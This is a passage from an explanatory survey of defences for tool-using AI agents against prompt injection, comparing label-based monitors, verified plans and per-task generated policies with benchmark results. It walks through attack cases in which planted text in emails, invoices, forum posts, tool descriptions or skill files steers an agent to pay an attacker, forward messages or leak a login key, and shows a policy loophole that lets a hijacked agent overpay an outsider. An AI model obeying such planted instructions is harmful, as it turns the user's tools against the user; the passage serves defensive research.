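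Before opening a variable, the planner must write down why it can't leave the data hidden and which consequential calls will follow. It must also decide whether to ask the user to endorse the data. If the user does, the software changes the data's label from U to T, and the context stays trusted. If the planner opens the data without asking, the context becomes permanently tainted, and the user must approve every later call that needs a trusted context. The software then opens all the other variables, since hiding them no longer helps. FIDES's monitor still checks every call, so a planner that ignores the advice can't bypass the policy, but it causes more questions for the user or fails the task.

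Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out ten to-do items listed in an email, each of which needs a consequential call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one question. Otherwise, the user has to approve ten calls. In general, endorsement requires one intervention however many consequential calls follow, while approval requires one per call. The planner is therefore instructed to ask for endorsement when more than one consequential call would follow.

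The planner has to estimate *m* before it reads the list, and the estimate can be wrong. If the list contains only things to look up, the question was unnecessary. If the planner expects one action and finds ten, reading the list has already tainted its context, and the user gets ten prompts.

Some tasks can be completed without asking the user anything. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a summary of three appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner noted that no consequential calls would follow, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without endorsement. But the link in its reply came from an untrusted email, and text planted there could have replaced it with a link to an attacker's site. The policies wouldn't have prevented this, because they cover tool calls but not the agent's replies.

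The choice doesn't reduce the number of questions for the refund either. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and the whole transaction list is untrusted, the user can endorse the list or approve the payment, and each takes one question. Approving the payment is safer because it covers only that payment.

Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for confidential data. The user must approve each release separately and can't declassify a whole document in one step, because whether a release is acceptable depends heavily on the situation.

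### What the planner's knowledge is worth

The table shows AgentDojo results, averaged over five runs:

| Model and agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Load | Completed, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |
| o3-mini, FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| o3-mini, Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| o4-mini, FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% |
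| o4-mini, Prudentia | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5, Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o3-mini, the share of tasks completed without approvals rises from 24.3% for the undefended agent to 59.1% for Prudentia. FIDES alone achieves much of this gain. With o4-mini, Prudentia roughly halves the approval load compared with FIDES. It completes slightly fewer tasks overall, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

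Prudentia does best with GPT-5, asking about one question for every eleven tasks completed (a load of 7.3 over 97 tasks), compared with about one for every two with FIDES. A more capable model doesn't lower the load by itself, since FIDES has a higher load with GPT-5 than with o3-mini. With GPT-4o, the extra instructions made the agent ask three times as many questions and complete fewer tasks without approval. Knowing the policies seems to help only planners that reason fairly well.

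All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably use the information at least as well as GPT-5 did, but the tests don't show this. The longer instructions and extra planning steps also raise the cost. With GPT-4o, the average banking task cost 3.9 cents with Prudentia, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 0.4 cents with labels only, although the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

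Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. WASP uses imitation GitLab and Reddit sites where an attacker has planted instructions in an issue or a post. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote something. Prudentia hides everything that other users wrote and shows the planner only the site's own buttons and text boxes. Actions such as clicking and typing need a trusted context.

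Over 84 test cases with each of four models, no attack succeeded and Prudentia needed no approvals. The undefended agent needed 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task on average, depending on the site and model. Attacks diverted it in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent with every model, because the planted text couldn't disrupt its planning.

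These tasks suit the method well, though, because the planner can comment or upvote without reading any posts. If the user asked it to upvote the most helpful answer, a person or a model would have to read the answers first. The planner could have the quarantined model read them and choose, but then an attacker's answer could influence the choice.

### What one mistaken endorsement permits

Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo either, but for that result they assumed that a person would review and stop any consequential call that came from planted text. They counted interventions only in runs without attacks and didn't test real users. Their assumption is far too optimistic, since people in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

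When the planner never opens untrusted data, as on WASP, no call needs approval, so the guarantee depends only on the labels and the monitor, and the user's attention doesn't matter. The guarantee is weaker in data-dependent tasks, where the last check is the user's answer to an approval request.

A single mistaken endorsement can let many harmful calls run, while a mistaken approval of a single call lets only that call run. Suppose an attacker has added ten harmful items to the to-do list, and the user notices a problem with probability *s* each time the software asks. The chance that all ten harmful calls run is (1 − *s*)¹⁰ with separate approvals and 1 − *s* with one endorsement. If *s* is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, these chances are 23% and 86%.

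If the user abandons the task on first noticing a bad call, an average of 4.9 harmful calls run with separate approvals and 8.6 with endorsement. This calculation assumes, probably not quite correctly, that users are equally alert to both kinds of question and that their answers are independent. Testers in Anthropic's study missed more after dozens of prompts than early in a session, which favours asking once. But someone checking a long email in one go may overlook a single bad line. Kolluri and colleagues didn't measure how well people judge endorsement requests.

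Once the user has endorsed an email, the context counts as trusted, so an instruction in that email can also lead the agent to use any of its consequential tools, including for kinds of action the user didn't have in mind. The confidentiality rule allows a trusted decision to send data to people the data's label excludes, and after a mistaken endorsement the attacker's decision can count as trusted. The agent could then send private files to a stranger without asking the user again.

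Two safeguards limit the damage an attacker can do. An endorsement covers only the variables that the planner named, so other untrusted data stays hidden. The monitor also uses fixed rules to determine when a call needs approval, so an attacker can't change the outcome with persuasive text. The attacker can still try to mislead the user through the content of the approval request. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users the label and origin of the data, but leave the design of such prompts to future work. They also point out that an agent can pass the policy check even if it has misunderstood the user's request.

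### Four ways to clear a block

When the monitor in *APPA* (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) blocks a call, it also lists the steps that would make the call acceptable, and the agent can choose one of them.

The monitor checks each call twice. The first check, before the call runs, accounts for what the tool is about to read. If *L* is the context's current label and *d* is the declared label of the tool's result, the monitor applies the policy to *L* ⊔ *d* instead of *L* alone. This matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as the test tool `share_legal_packet`, which fetches a confidential finance document and emails it. Before the call, the agent hasn't read anything secret, so a check on *L* alone would let the document go to an outside law firm. The label *L* ⊔ *d* excludes the law firm, so the monitor refuses the call before the tool opens the document.

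The second check compares the tool's actual result with its declared label before the model sees the result. The tool has already run by then, so this check protects the model's context but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

The first check also warns the agent when a permitted read would restrict what it can do later. Suppose an agent has to read a customer's support ticket, which only staff may see, and then file a public bug report. The agent is allowed to read the ticket, but afterwards it could no longer publish anything from that context. The monitor holds the read until the agent accepts this restriction or chooses another route.

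*APPA* distinguishes four kinds of step that can clear a block. The examples are from its own benchmark of office tasks:

| Step | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a missing action | Log a legal clearance before emailing contract terms to a client | The record of completed actions |
| Get a ruling on this one call | Obtain outside approval for a wire transfer | Nothing beyond the call |
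| Transform or classify the data | Remove personal details from a staff record before emailing a colleague's name | The label of the data in question |
| Read in a disposable branch | Read a public forum thread separately, then file an internal ticket | Nothing in the main context, unless the branch returns a result |

Which of these helps depends on why the action was blocked. A missing log entry is easy to supply. If the context is already too restricted to send something, *APPA* proves that only a ruling or a transformation (including a classification) can clear the block. Reading more data can't help, because labels only ever become more restrictive. A branch has to be made before the read that restricts the context. If a rule allows something only once, then after it has happened, only a ruling can permit it again.

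For a given blocked call, the possible combinations of these steps form a finite graph, so the monitor can search all of it. A second part of the theorem guarantees that the search finds a way to clear the block if the registered steps allow one, and otherwise reports that there is none. The search doesn't account for events outside the model, such as an administrator giving someone access to a file.

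### Rulings and branches

A ruling comes from an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The developer sets in advance what each authority may approve. *APPA* proves that a ruling covers one exact call and leaves every label unchanged, so the agent can't reuse the ruling for a different recipient or amount. Even a model under an attacker's complete control can't get an exception that no authority has the power to grant, though an authority may still mistakenly grant one that is within its power.

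Ruling on each risky call is the opposite choice from endorsement. A mistaken ruling lets one bad call through, while a mistaken endorsement may let through many, but ten risky calls need ten rulings. If a person makes the rulings, the to-do list task again requires ten questions. If a model makes them, the user doesn't have to answer any, but the outcome depends on how well that model resists attack. *APPA* doesn't report how many questions its agents would ask people, and leaves approval fatigue for further study.

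A disposable branch is a copy of the agent's context that starts with the same label. Reading a suspicious web page there taints only the branch. *APPA* proves that if the agent discards the branch, the main context keeps exactly the label it had. If the branch returns a result, the main context takes on that result's label. Rulings don't carry over in either direction. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions taken from it, such as sending an email.

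The agent can get information back from a branch by fixing the format of the answer before the branch reads anything. The format can include choices from a fixed list and numbers within set limits, but no free text. For example, a branch that reads a public list of software problems might return a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. As with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, such an answer can't carry planted instructions, but an attacker can still make the branch report a minor problem as critical. Someone has to decide in advance whether the agent may treat the answer as trusted.

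The agent can also work with the "unknown" results of unlabelled tools until a sensitive call depends on one. A classifier registered by the developer then assigns a label, up to a limit set beforehand. If no suitable classifier exists, the monitor blocks the call. The guarantee is as strong as with complete labels only if the classifier never rates data as more trusted or more public than it is.

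Developers can therefore start by labelling only the tools that feed into sensitive actions. But each way to resolve a blocked action needs its own preparation. Developers have to register the authorities and their limits, supply the software that removes personal details, and specify which answers from a branch count as trusted. This preparation reduces the number of questions the user has to answer.

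### How much recovery helps

*APPA* reports 6,600 test runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The runs cover 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, and 20 office tasks that the system's developers wrote. In half of the runs, the agent's instructions encouraged it to take shortcuts and obey instructions it found in data.

No attack succeeded in any of the full system's 1,320 runs. Depending on the model and instructions, the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the office tasks. Unguarded versions completed about as many office tasks, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 38% of their runs.

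With Luna, the full system completed 88.0% of the office tasks. Completion fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without the monitor's suggested remedies. No attack succeeded with either part removed, so the checks were enough to stop these attacks, but the agent needed the recovery steps to finish many of the tasks.

The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 tasks, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence. The developers designed the office tasks to exercise the system's own features. They compared the system with two FIDES configurations they had set up themselves, which completed 36% to 46% of the office tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. Those configurations had no rules for some things the tasks depend on, such as the order of steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general.

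*APPA* gives two reasons for not using AgentDojo. First, GPT-5.6 Luna never obeyed a planted instruction in 160 undefended office runs on AgentDojo, so a defence could not lower the attack success rate. Second, most AgentDojo tasks end as soon as the agent has acted, so a clean context has little chance to help. The lack of successful attacks doesn't affect Prudentia's load, which was measured in runs without attacks.

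### Results that outlast a request

An agent that remembers earlier work can carry untrusted data from one request to the next. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner reads the stored invoice, it may follow the planted instruction, even if it didn't on Monday. If the planner doesn't read the invoice, the attacker's account number may still end up in the payment.

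SPA stores each result with its label and a separate description. On Tuesday the planner receives only the description, which gives the data's meaning, its format, and the request it came from. The planner writes a complete plan, and the software checks the labels along every path before any tool runs. The stored account number still has the untrusted label from Monday, so the check rejects the plan. The check would also reject a plan to pay a genuine invoice that had the same label.

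To test this, the researchers split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. The planner was GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. The agent completed 62.5% of the tasks without label checks and 35.3% with them. On the original single-request tasks, the figures were 53.0% and 29.0%. About half of all runs with checks ended because the software rejected the plan.

Hiding the stored data from the planner lowered completion much less. With label checks off, showing the planner the stored values raised completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%. Most of the loss therefore comes from forbidding untrusted data in important actions.

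The security results are less informative because attacks succeeded in at most 0.6% of runs even without label checks, which left the checks almost nothing to prevent. *SPA* acknowledges that these attacks barely test the danger of planted text that takes effect only on a later request.

SPA never lets the planner revise a rejected plan, to prevent it from adjusting an unsafe plan until the check accepts it. This seems stricter than necessary. The check uses the plan, the policies and the labels, and no tool has run yet, so a rejection needn't expose the planner to new outside text. If the check is sound, the number of earlier rejections doesn't make an accepted plan less safe.

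Repairs wouldn't help with Tuesday's payment, because every plan to pay the invoice needs the untrusted account number. For such cases, *SPA* suggests that future systems could endorse data for a limited purpose after an explicit check. The limit would be particularly important in an agent with a memory. If the software stored a general endorsement with the invoice, an endorsement made by mistake on Monday would still apply on Tuesday.

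### Repairing a plan before it runs

*Soteria* does let the planner try again, up to eight times. Its rules concern the order of calls and the source of their arguments. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. In symbols, for every call *c* to the cancellation tool there must be a call *c*′ to the flight-status tool such that:

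*c*′ ≺ *c*, reservation(*c*′) = reservation(*c*), and result(*c*′) = "not flown",

where ≺ means "comes before".

Suppose the planner writes a plan that looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours, but omits the flight check. An automated verifier called Dafny examines every path through the plan and finds one that reaches the cancellation without that check. The planner then receives the rule the plan broke and can add the missing step before the agent acts. The verifier also checks that each call's inputs meet the tool's requirements and that the plan can't get stuck halfway.

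The plan can branch on facts that the agent doesn't know yet, such as the time of booking. This lets the agent respond to data without adding new steps, as long as the plan covers the possibilities.

If the planner runs out of attempts, the agent goes ahead with the best plan so far, without asking the user for approval. A monitor still checks every call against the rules, so an unverified plan can't break them. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent uses the reason and the remaining steps of its plan to look for another way to continue, again without user approval. For example, if it tried to cancel too early, it can check the flight status first.

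The researchers tested this on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, counting only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the shop tasks. The best of four alternatives reached 56.0% and 46.5%. The average airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 for an agent with no guard, because the planner writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

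Verification by itself accounts for little of the improvement. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% with an unchecked plan and 46% with a verified one. Adding a library of ready-made procedures raised this to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%. Gemini 3 Flash completed 32%, 32%, 38% and 62% in the same four setups. The largest gain came from the monitor, which could stop a bad call and let the agent recover. The plan probably helped with that recovery, since agents with a rule-based monitor but no such plan completed only 50% and 36%, respectively, though that monitor also let some violations through.

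*Soteria* reports no rule violations with any model. This follows from the design, because the paper uses the same rules to block calls and to count violations. The count therefore doesn't show whether the rules are correct.

A language model drafted those rules from the company's written policy and the tool descriptions. The researchers then checked the drafts, went through the policy clause by clause and wrote the missing rules themselves. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They later had to correct some formulas and add others while auditing the results.

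Spending a few hours on the formulas is reasonable for an airline, which can reuse them for every customer. But the person who wants a refund has only a one-sentence request, with no written policy for the model to start from.

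## Policies that a model writes for each task

A language model can write a policy from that one sentence. It can work out that a refund needs `list_transactions` and `send_money` but not `send_email`, and can do the same for the next request without anyone's help. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes this for agents that do many kinds of work. Its system, Conseca, makes a policy that applies to one request and lapses when the task ends.

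### Writing the rules before reading any data

A language model called the policy generator receives the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools and some trusted context, such as the names of the user's files. Before the agent starts work, the policy generator writes constraints and gives a reason for each in plain English. Ordinary code then checks each tool call the agent proposes against the constraints. If the code refuses a call, the agent gets the reason and can propose something else.

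In one example, Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The generator forbids `delete_email` and allows `send_email` only if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains `@work.com`, and the subject contains "urgent".

The example also shows that a generated rule can differ from its stated reason. The reason requires the recipient to be on the work email list, but the condition accepts any address that contains `@work.com`, including `eve@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to a different domain. The enforcement code would let that email through because it checks only the condition. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or perhaps on other software, to compare the reasons with the constraints. Developers can also ask users to approve the policy before the agent starts.

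Developers decide which context the generator may trust, and more context allows tighter rules. With access to the address book, the generator can limit emails to Alice's own team instead of the whole company. But an outsider may be able to write some of that context. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction.

The researchers tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with one that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the reader to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the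 forwarding in every task except the one in which the user asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and included only one attack, so it shows that the idea can work but not how reliably.

### Using one model to restrain another

This approach can look circular because it uses a language model to guard against a language model's failings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* argues that Conseca's implicit assumption that its policy generator is safe undermines the guarantee.

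*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang, Tsai, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) answers the charge of circularity mainly by arguing that the policy generator is isolated from attackers. The generator may be just as easy to fool as the agent, but it reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, so text planted in a web page or a payment memo never reaches it. The paper also argues that translating one request into a policy is a small, well-defined job, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps and drift from its goal.

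Isolating the generator works well against attackers if its inputs are clean. But a user may paste in a stranger's text, and tool documentation can come from outside. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a tool's provider hides instructions in the tool's description, which the model reads before any tool has run. Sapien assumes that tools behave as documented, so it doesn't cover a dishonest provider.

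Isolation also doesn't prevent mistakes that can happen without an attacker. The generator can mistranslate a clear request, as in the `@work.com` rule. If the request is vague, such as "handle my inbox", even a faithful translation permits many actions. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox has emails from two Bobs, Sapien's policy allows a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such requests and ask the user what they meant.

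Keeping outside data from the generator also means it can't write a good policy for some tasks. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in their manager's email, the generator can't tell which actions to allow, because it hasn't seen the email. Conseca has no good solution to this. It also checks each call separately, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that a hijacked agent could do harm by combining calls that each look harmless. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an agent that floods someone's inbox with emails that would each be harmless alone.

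### Rules about sequences and results

Sapien's policies describe whole sequences of calls. They use the notation of regular expressions, which programmers normally use to describe patterns in text, with tool calls in place of letters:

| Expression | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `read_inbox . send_email` | Reading the inbox, then sending one email |
| `read_inbox + read_calendar` | One or the other |
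| `search_web*` | Any number of searches |
| `(A) \|\| (B)` | Both jobs, with their steps mixed in any order |

The monitor allows a call if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. *P* is therefore the set of all beginnings of permitted sequences, including the empty trace, and the usual proof by induction applies.

A policy can also save the result of a call under a name and use it in later conditions. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must read the list of invoices first, the vendor must be Acme, and the amount must match the one in the list. The generator writes such conditions as short Python functions.

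This lets the generator set conditions on data it hasn't seen. For example, it can require a payment to equal the amount on Acme's invoice. An attacker who wrote some of that data still can't change the condition.

### A policy for the refund

Tiffany and colleagues use the same refund request as an example of why policies need this ability. They describe the policy only in words: the agent must list the transactions, and may then send money only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the past week's transactions. A literal version in roughly Sapien's notation would be:

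```
list_transactions@history
  . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me),
               amount=PREDICATE(was_paid))

def paid_me(recipient):
    return any(t.sender == recipient
               for t in received_last_week(history.result))

def was_paid(amount):
    return any(t.amount == amount
               for t in received_last_week(history.result))
```

`@history` saves the list of transactions, and `received_last_week` selects the payments the user received in the past week. The expression contains `send_money` once, without a star, so the agent can make only one payment.

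This version has a serious flaw. Suppose Alice sent the user $200 last week and the outsider sent one cent. A hijacked agent then asks to send $200 to the outsider. The recipient passes because the outsider sent money last week, and the amount passes because someone sent $200 that week. The outsider makes a profit of $199.99. If *n* people each sent a different amount, the two conditions allow *n*² different payments, of which only *n* are refunds.

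The recipient and the amount have to come from the same transaction record. If *H* is the set of payments received last week, the policy should require that:

there is a payment *t* in *H* with recipient = sender(*t*) and amount = amount(*t*).

The literal version requires only that some payment has the right sender and some payment, possibly a different one, has the right amount. This mistake is easy to make because each of Sapien's conditions checks one argument of the proposed call, so the condition on the amount can't depend on which recipient the agent has chosen.

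A generator could avoid this if the bank also provided a tool, here called `get_payment`, that returns a single record:

```
list_transactions . get_payment@p
  . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
               amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))

def is_sender(recipient):
    return (in_last_week(p.result)
            and recipient == p.result.sender)

def is_amount(amount):
    return amount == p.result.amount
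```

Both conditions now refer to the same payment, so the outsider can get back only the cent they sent. A hijacked agent could still refund the outsider instead of Alice, because the request doesn't identify the right person. The policy would be even simpler with a tool that took only a payment's reference number and refunded that payment. Tiffany and colleagues note that policies work best with narrow tools like this one.

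Sapien doesn't require anyone to label the transaction list, but the generator has to choose the right fields. The policy above works because it compares the account and amount the bank recorded. If it took the account number from the memo instead, the outsider could supply any account.

### Filling in part of the policy later

Some requests point to a document that describes most of the work. For "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the generator can predict only that the agent must fetch the page. Sapien lets the generator leave a gap in the policy for the remaining actions. Once the agent has fetched the page, the generator reads it and writes a policy for the tasks it finds, and the software inserts that policy into the gap.

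This gives up isolation, since the generator now reads outside data. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the instructions to the page, as if they had pasted it into the request. Anyone who can edit the list could add a harmful task without tricking a model. Their argument seems right if only the user can edit the list. It's less convincing if strangers can comment on the page, because the generator may also read the comments, and the user meant to delegate only to the list.

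The effect resembles endorsement in Prudentia, except that the software doesn't prompt the user. The damage may also be smaller, because the agent gets only the permissions that the generator predicts the listed tasks will need, as long as planted text hasn't manipulated that prediction.

### Asking a model a narrow question

Ordinary code can't check whether an email is a faithful summary of a document. For such cases, a Sapien policy can include a yes-or-no question for a model to answer. If the user asks the agent to summarise `notes.md` and email the summary to Alice, the model compares the email with the document, and code checks that the email goes to Alice.

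The document may contain planted text that makes the model output yes, but that output can only add a restriction. Even if the model always outputs yes, the agent can send only one email, and only to Alice. This use of a model is much safer than Claude Code's auto mode, in which the classifier's approval is often enough for an action to run.

### Keeping track of progress

Sapien converts each policy into a nondeterministic finite automaton, whose states mark points of progress and whose transitions represent permitted calls. In a nondeterministic automaton, one call may lead to several states, so the monitor keeps a list of pairs (*q*, *ρ*), where *q* is a state the agent could have reached and *ρ* contains the results saved on the way there. The monitor allows a call if at least one pair permits it.

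Suppose the user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob. Each job is a search followed by an action, and the agent may interleave the two jobs. The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, because the agent could reasonably search for "Acme" or "invoice".

| The agent's call | What could be true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | This was the search for the invoice, or the search for Bob's question |
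| Search for "Acme" | Both searches are done, but either could have been the one for the invoice |
| Forward email 9 | The Acme search was the one for the invoice, since email 9 is an Acme invoice and came from that search |
| Reply to email 7 | Both jobs are done |

The monitor keeps both possibilities open after the first call, because choosing one at that point might have assigned the Bob search to the invoice and later blocked the right email from being forwarded. Checks that don't involve a model took less than a millisecond per step.

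When Sapien blocks a call, it returns the failed argument and the condition to the agent, and never asks the user. On long tasks, the agent recovered from 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo's short tasks, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 blocked ones. The blocked call was usually the payment or email that the task required, so the agent had no other way to complete the task.

### Assuming that the attacker controls the agent

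Most tests plant an instruction and check whether the agent obeys it, so the result depends on both the model's resistance and on the policy. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that the attacker already has full control of the agent. They count an attack as successful if the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They also assume that any model asked a yes-or-no question answers yes, and that a gap filled using the attacker's text permits every tool. They trust the generator only when its inputs are clean.

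They applied this test to AgentDojo and Toolathlon. In the version of AgentDojo they used, pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gave 949 attacks. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, often with dozens of steps, and 32 applications with more than 600 tools in total. It has no attacker goals, so they wrote 212 that misuse tools the task needs. In one, the agent is compiling feedback from job interviews, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire".

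The comparison is with an allowlist, which here means a model-written list of the tools permitted for the task. The table shows the share of attacks that the policies ruled out:

| Benchmark and model | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
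| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Allowlists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool unrelated to the task. They do badly on Toolathlon, where the attacks use the task's own tools. On both benchmarks, Sapien stops roughly half to two-thirds of the attacks that an allowlist does not stop. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks with 40 attacks, Sapien ruled out 62.5% to 85.0% of the attacks, depending on the model, while allowlists ruled out 22.5% to 35.0%.

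The allowlist is a weaker baseline than Conseca, which can also restrict a call's arguments, so the results don't show how much Sapien improves on Conseca.

This is a much harsher test than usual, and the results don't depend on how well the agent resists persuasion. An attack certainly fails if the policy forbids a tool it needs, but the other results aren't proofs. For those cases, the researchers tried the benchmark's own attack sequence, then had Gemini 3.8 Flash search for a way through, and decided any remaining cases by hand. A cleverer search might find an attack that they missed.

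### How attacks get past the policy

Tiffany and colleagues sort the attacks that remain into three groups:

| Cause | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a harmful action from a proper one requires understanding its content, or the user delegated to untrusted data | 82.1% | 84% |
| The generator wrote a looser rule than it could have | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left tools that only read data unrestricted | 16.1% | None |

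Better policy writing alone won't solve the largest group. A policy can require the agent to write feedback to a particular file, but code can't determine whether the feedback is honest. More than a third of the successful AgentDojo attacks have a single goal, to make the agent say a certain sentence to the user. A monitor of tool calls can't prevent that, because saying the sentence doesn't involve a tool call.

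The loose rules are ordinary mistakes. On Toolathlon, the generator often restricted writing to the right folder but not to the right file. On AgentDojo, one policy fixed which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient, so a hijacked agent could redirect the payment. Another policy contained a misspelled argument name, which left the real argument unrestricted. Checking policies against the tools' definitions would catch the misspelling but not the missing restriction on the recipient.

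Restricting read-only tools could stop the agent from looking in a place that nobody anticipated. But a policy that allows free browsing permits an attack in AgentDojo whose only goal is to make the agent visit a particular web address.

### What the proof covers

Let *P*ᵤ be the policy that the generator writes for a request *u*. The theorem for handwritten policies also applies to *P*ᵤ, however bad that policy is, but it doesn't imply that *P*ᵤ excludes any particular attack. The 93.2% and 64.6% measure how often *P*ᵤ excludes attacks whose goals the researchers or the benchmark's designers thought of. They don't show how often *P*ᵤ allows other actions that the user wouldn't accept, such as refunding the wrong person by mistake.

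Sapien's additional features complicate the guarantee slightly. If a policy depends on a model's yes-or-no answer, the only guaranteed limits are those that would hold if the answer were always yes. If the generator fills a gap using outside data, whoever wrote that data can influence *P*ᵤ itself.

### Tasks completed and time spent

A tight policy can also block the user's own task. On AgentDojo, the agent completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy, depending on the model. With allowlists, it completed up to two fewer. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, the agent with Sapien performed within 4% of the unrestricted agent. On the 20-task sample, the four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

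Most of the failures happen because the generator guesses wrongly about data it can't see. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", taken from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another case, the user asked to change a standing order for rent, but the bank had stored it as a one-time payment, so the checking model rejected the update.

A more precise policy can also allow actions that a coarser one would block. In one task, the agent had to carry out a to-do list from an email. The allowlist generator withheld `send_email` because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything, so the task failed when the list called for a reply. Sapien left a gap in its policy and then allowed an email only to the person who had sent the list.

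Sapien's main drawback is the delay it adds. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, compared with 18 to 23 for an allowlist. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 with no policy. Someone who wants a simple refund may wait a minute before the agent opens the transaction list. The delay matters less for long jobs. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. That 131-second difference is less than the 148 seconds spent writing the policy, partly because the policy helped the agent finish in fewer steps. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar requests and starting the agent as soon as the first part of its policy is ready.

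### Rewriting rules along the way

Progent's rules restrict one tool call at a time, and either a person or a model can write them. Tiffany and colleagues explain that the model first writes rules from the user's request. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules need updating based on the result, and may then rewrite them.

For the refund, Progent's model could read the transaction list and then allow a payment of exactly $200 to Alice's account. This ties the amount to the recipient without any special tool. But the model would then have read the outsider's memo before writing the rule, and the memo might lead it to name the outsider's account instead. An organisation's permanent prohibitions in Progent would still apply, but they are unlikely to forbid that payment. Sapien avoids this problem by fixing the condition before anyone reads the list.

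### Asking the user to confirm the rules

ClawGuard has the agent's own model write the rules before the first tool call and then asks the user to review them. The rules list the allowed and forbidden commands, file locations and network addresses. A call that matches neither list goes to the user for approval. A fixed set of prohibitions, such as a ban on reading stored passwords and keys, overrides anything the model writes or the user changes.

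In Zhao and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary as `~/reports/summary.md`. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server. The task's rules forbid running shell commands, and the fixed rules forbid reading the key, so the monitor blocks the theft for two separate reasons. But the rule for saving the summary lets the agent write anywhere in the `~/reports/` folder, so a hijacked agent could overwrite the user's other reports. Tiffany and colleagues found the same kind of looseness on Toolathlon. ClawGuard's rules also cannot tie a payment's amount to a transaction record.

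Zhao and colleagues tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. None of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with ClawGuard, but at most 3.1% had succeeded without it, so there was little left to prevent. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions and in skill files (downloadable instructions that extend an agent's abilities) were a harder test:

| Benchmark | Attacks prevented, no defence | Attacks prevented, ClawGuard |
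|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | 75.9% | 94.2% |

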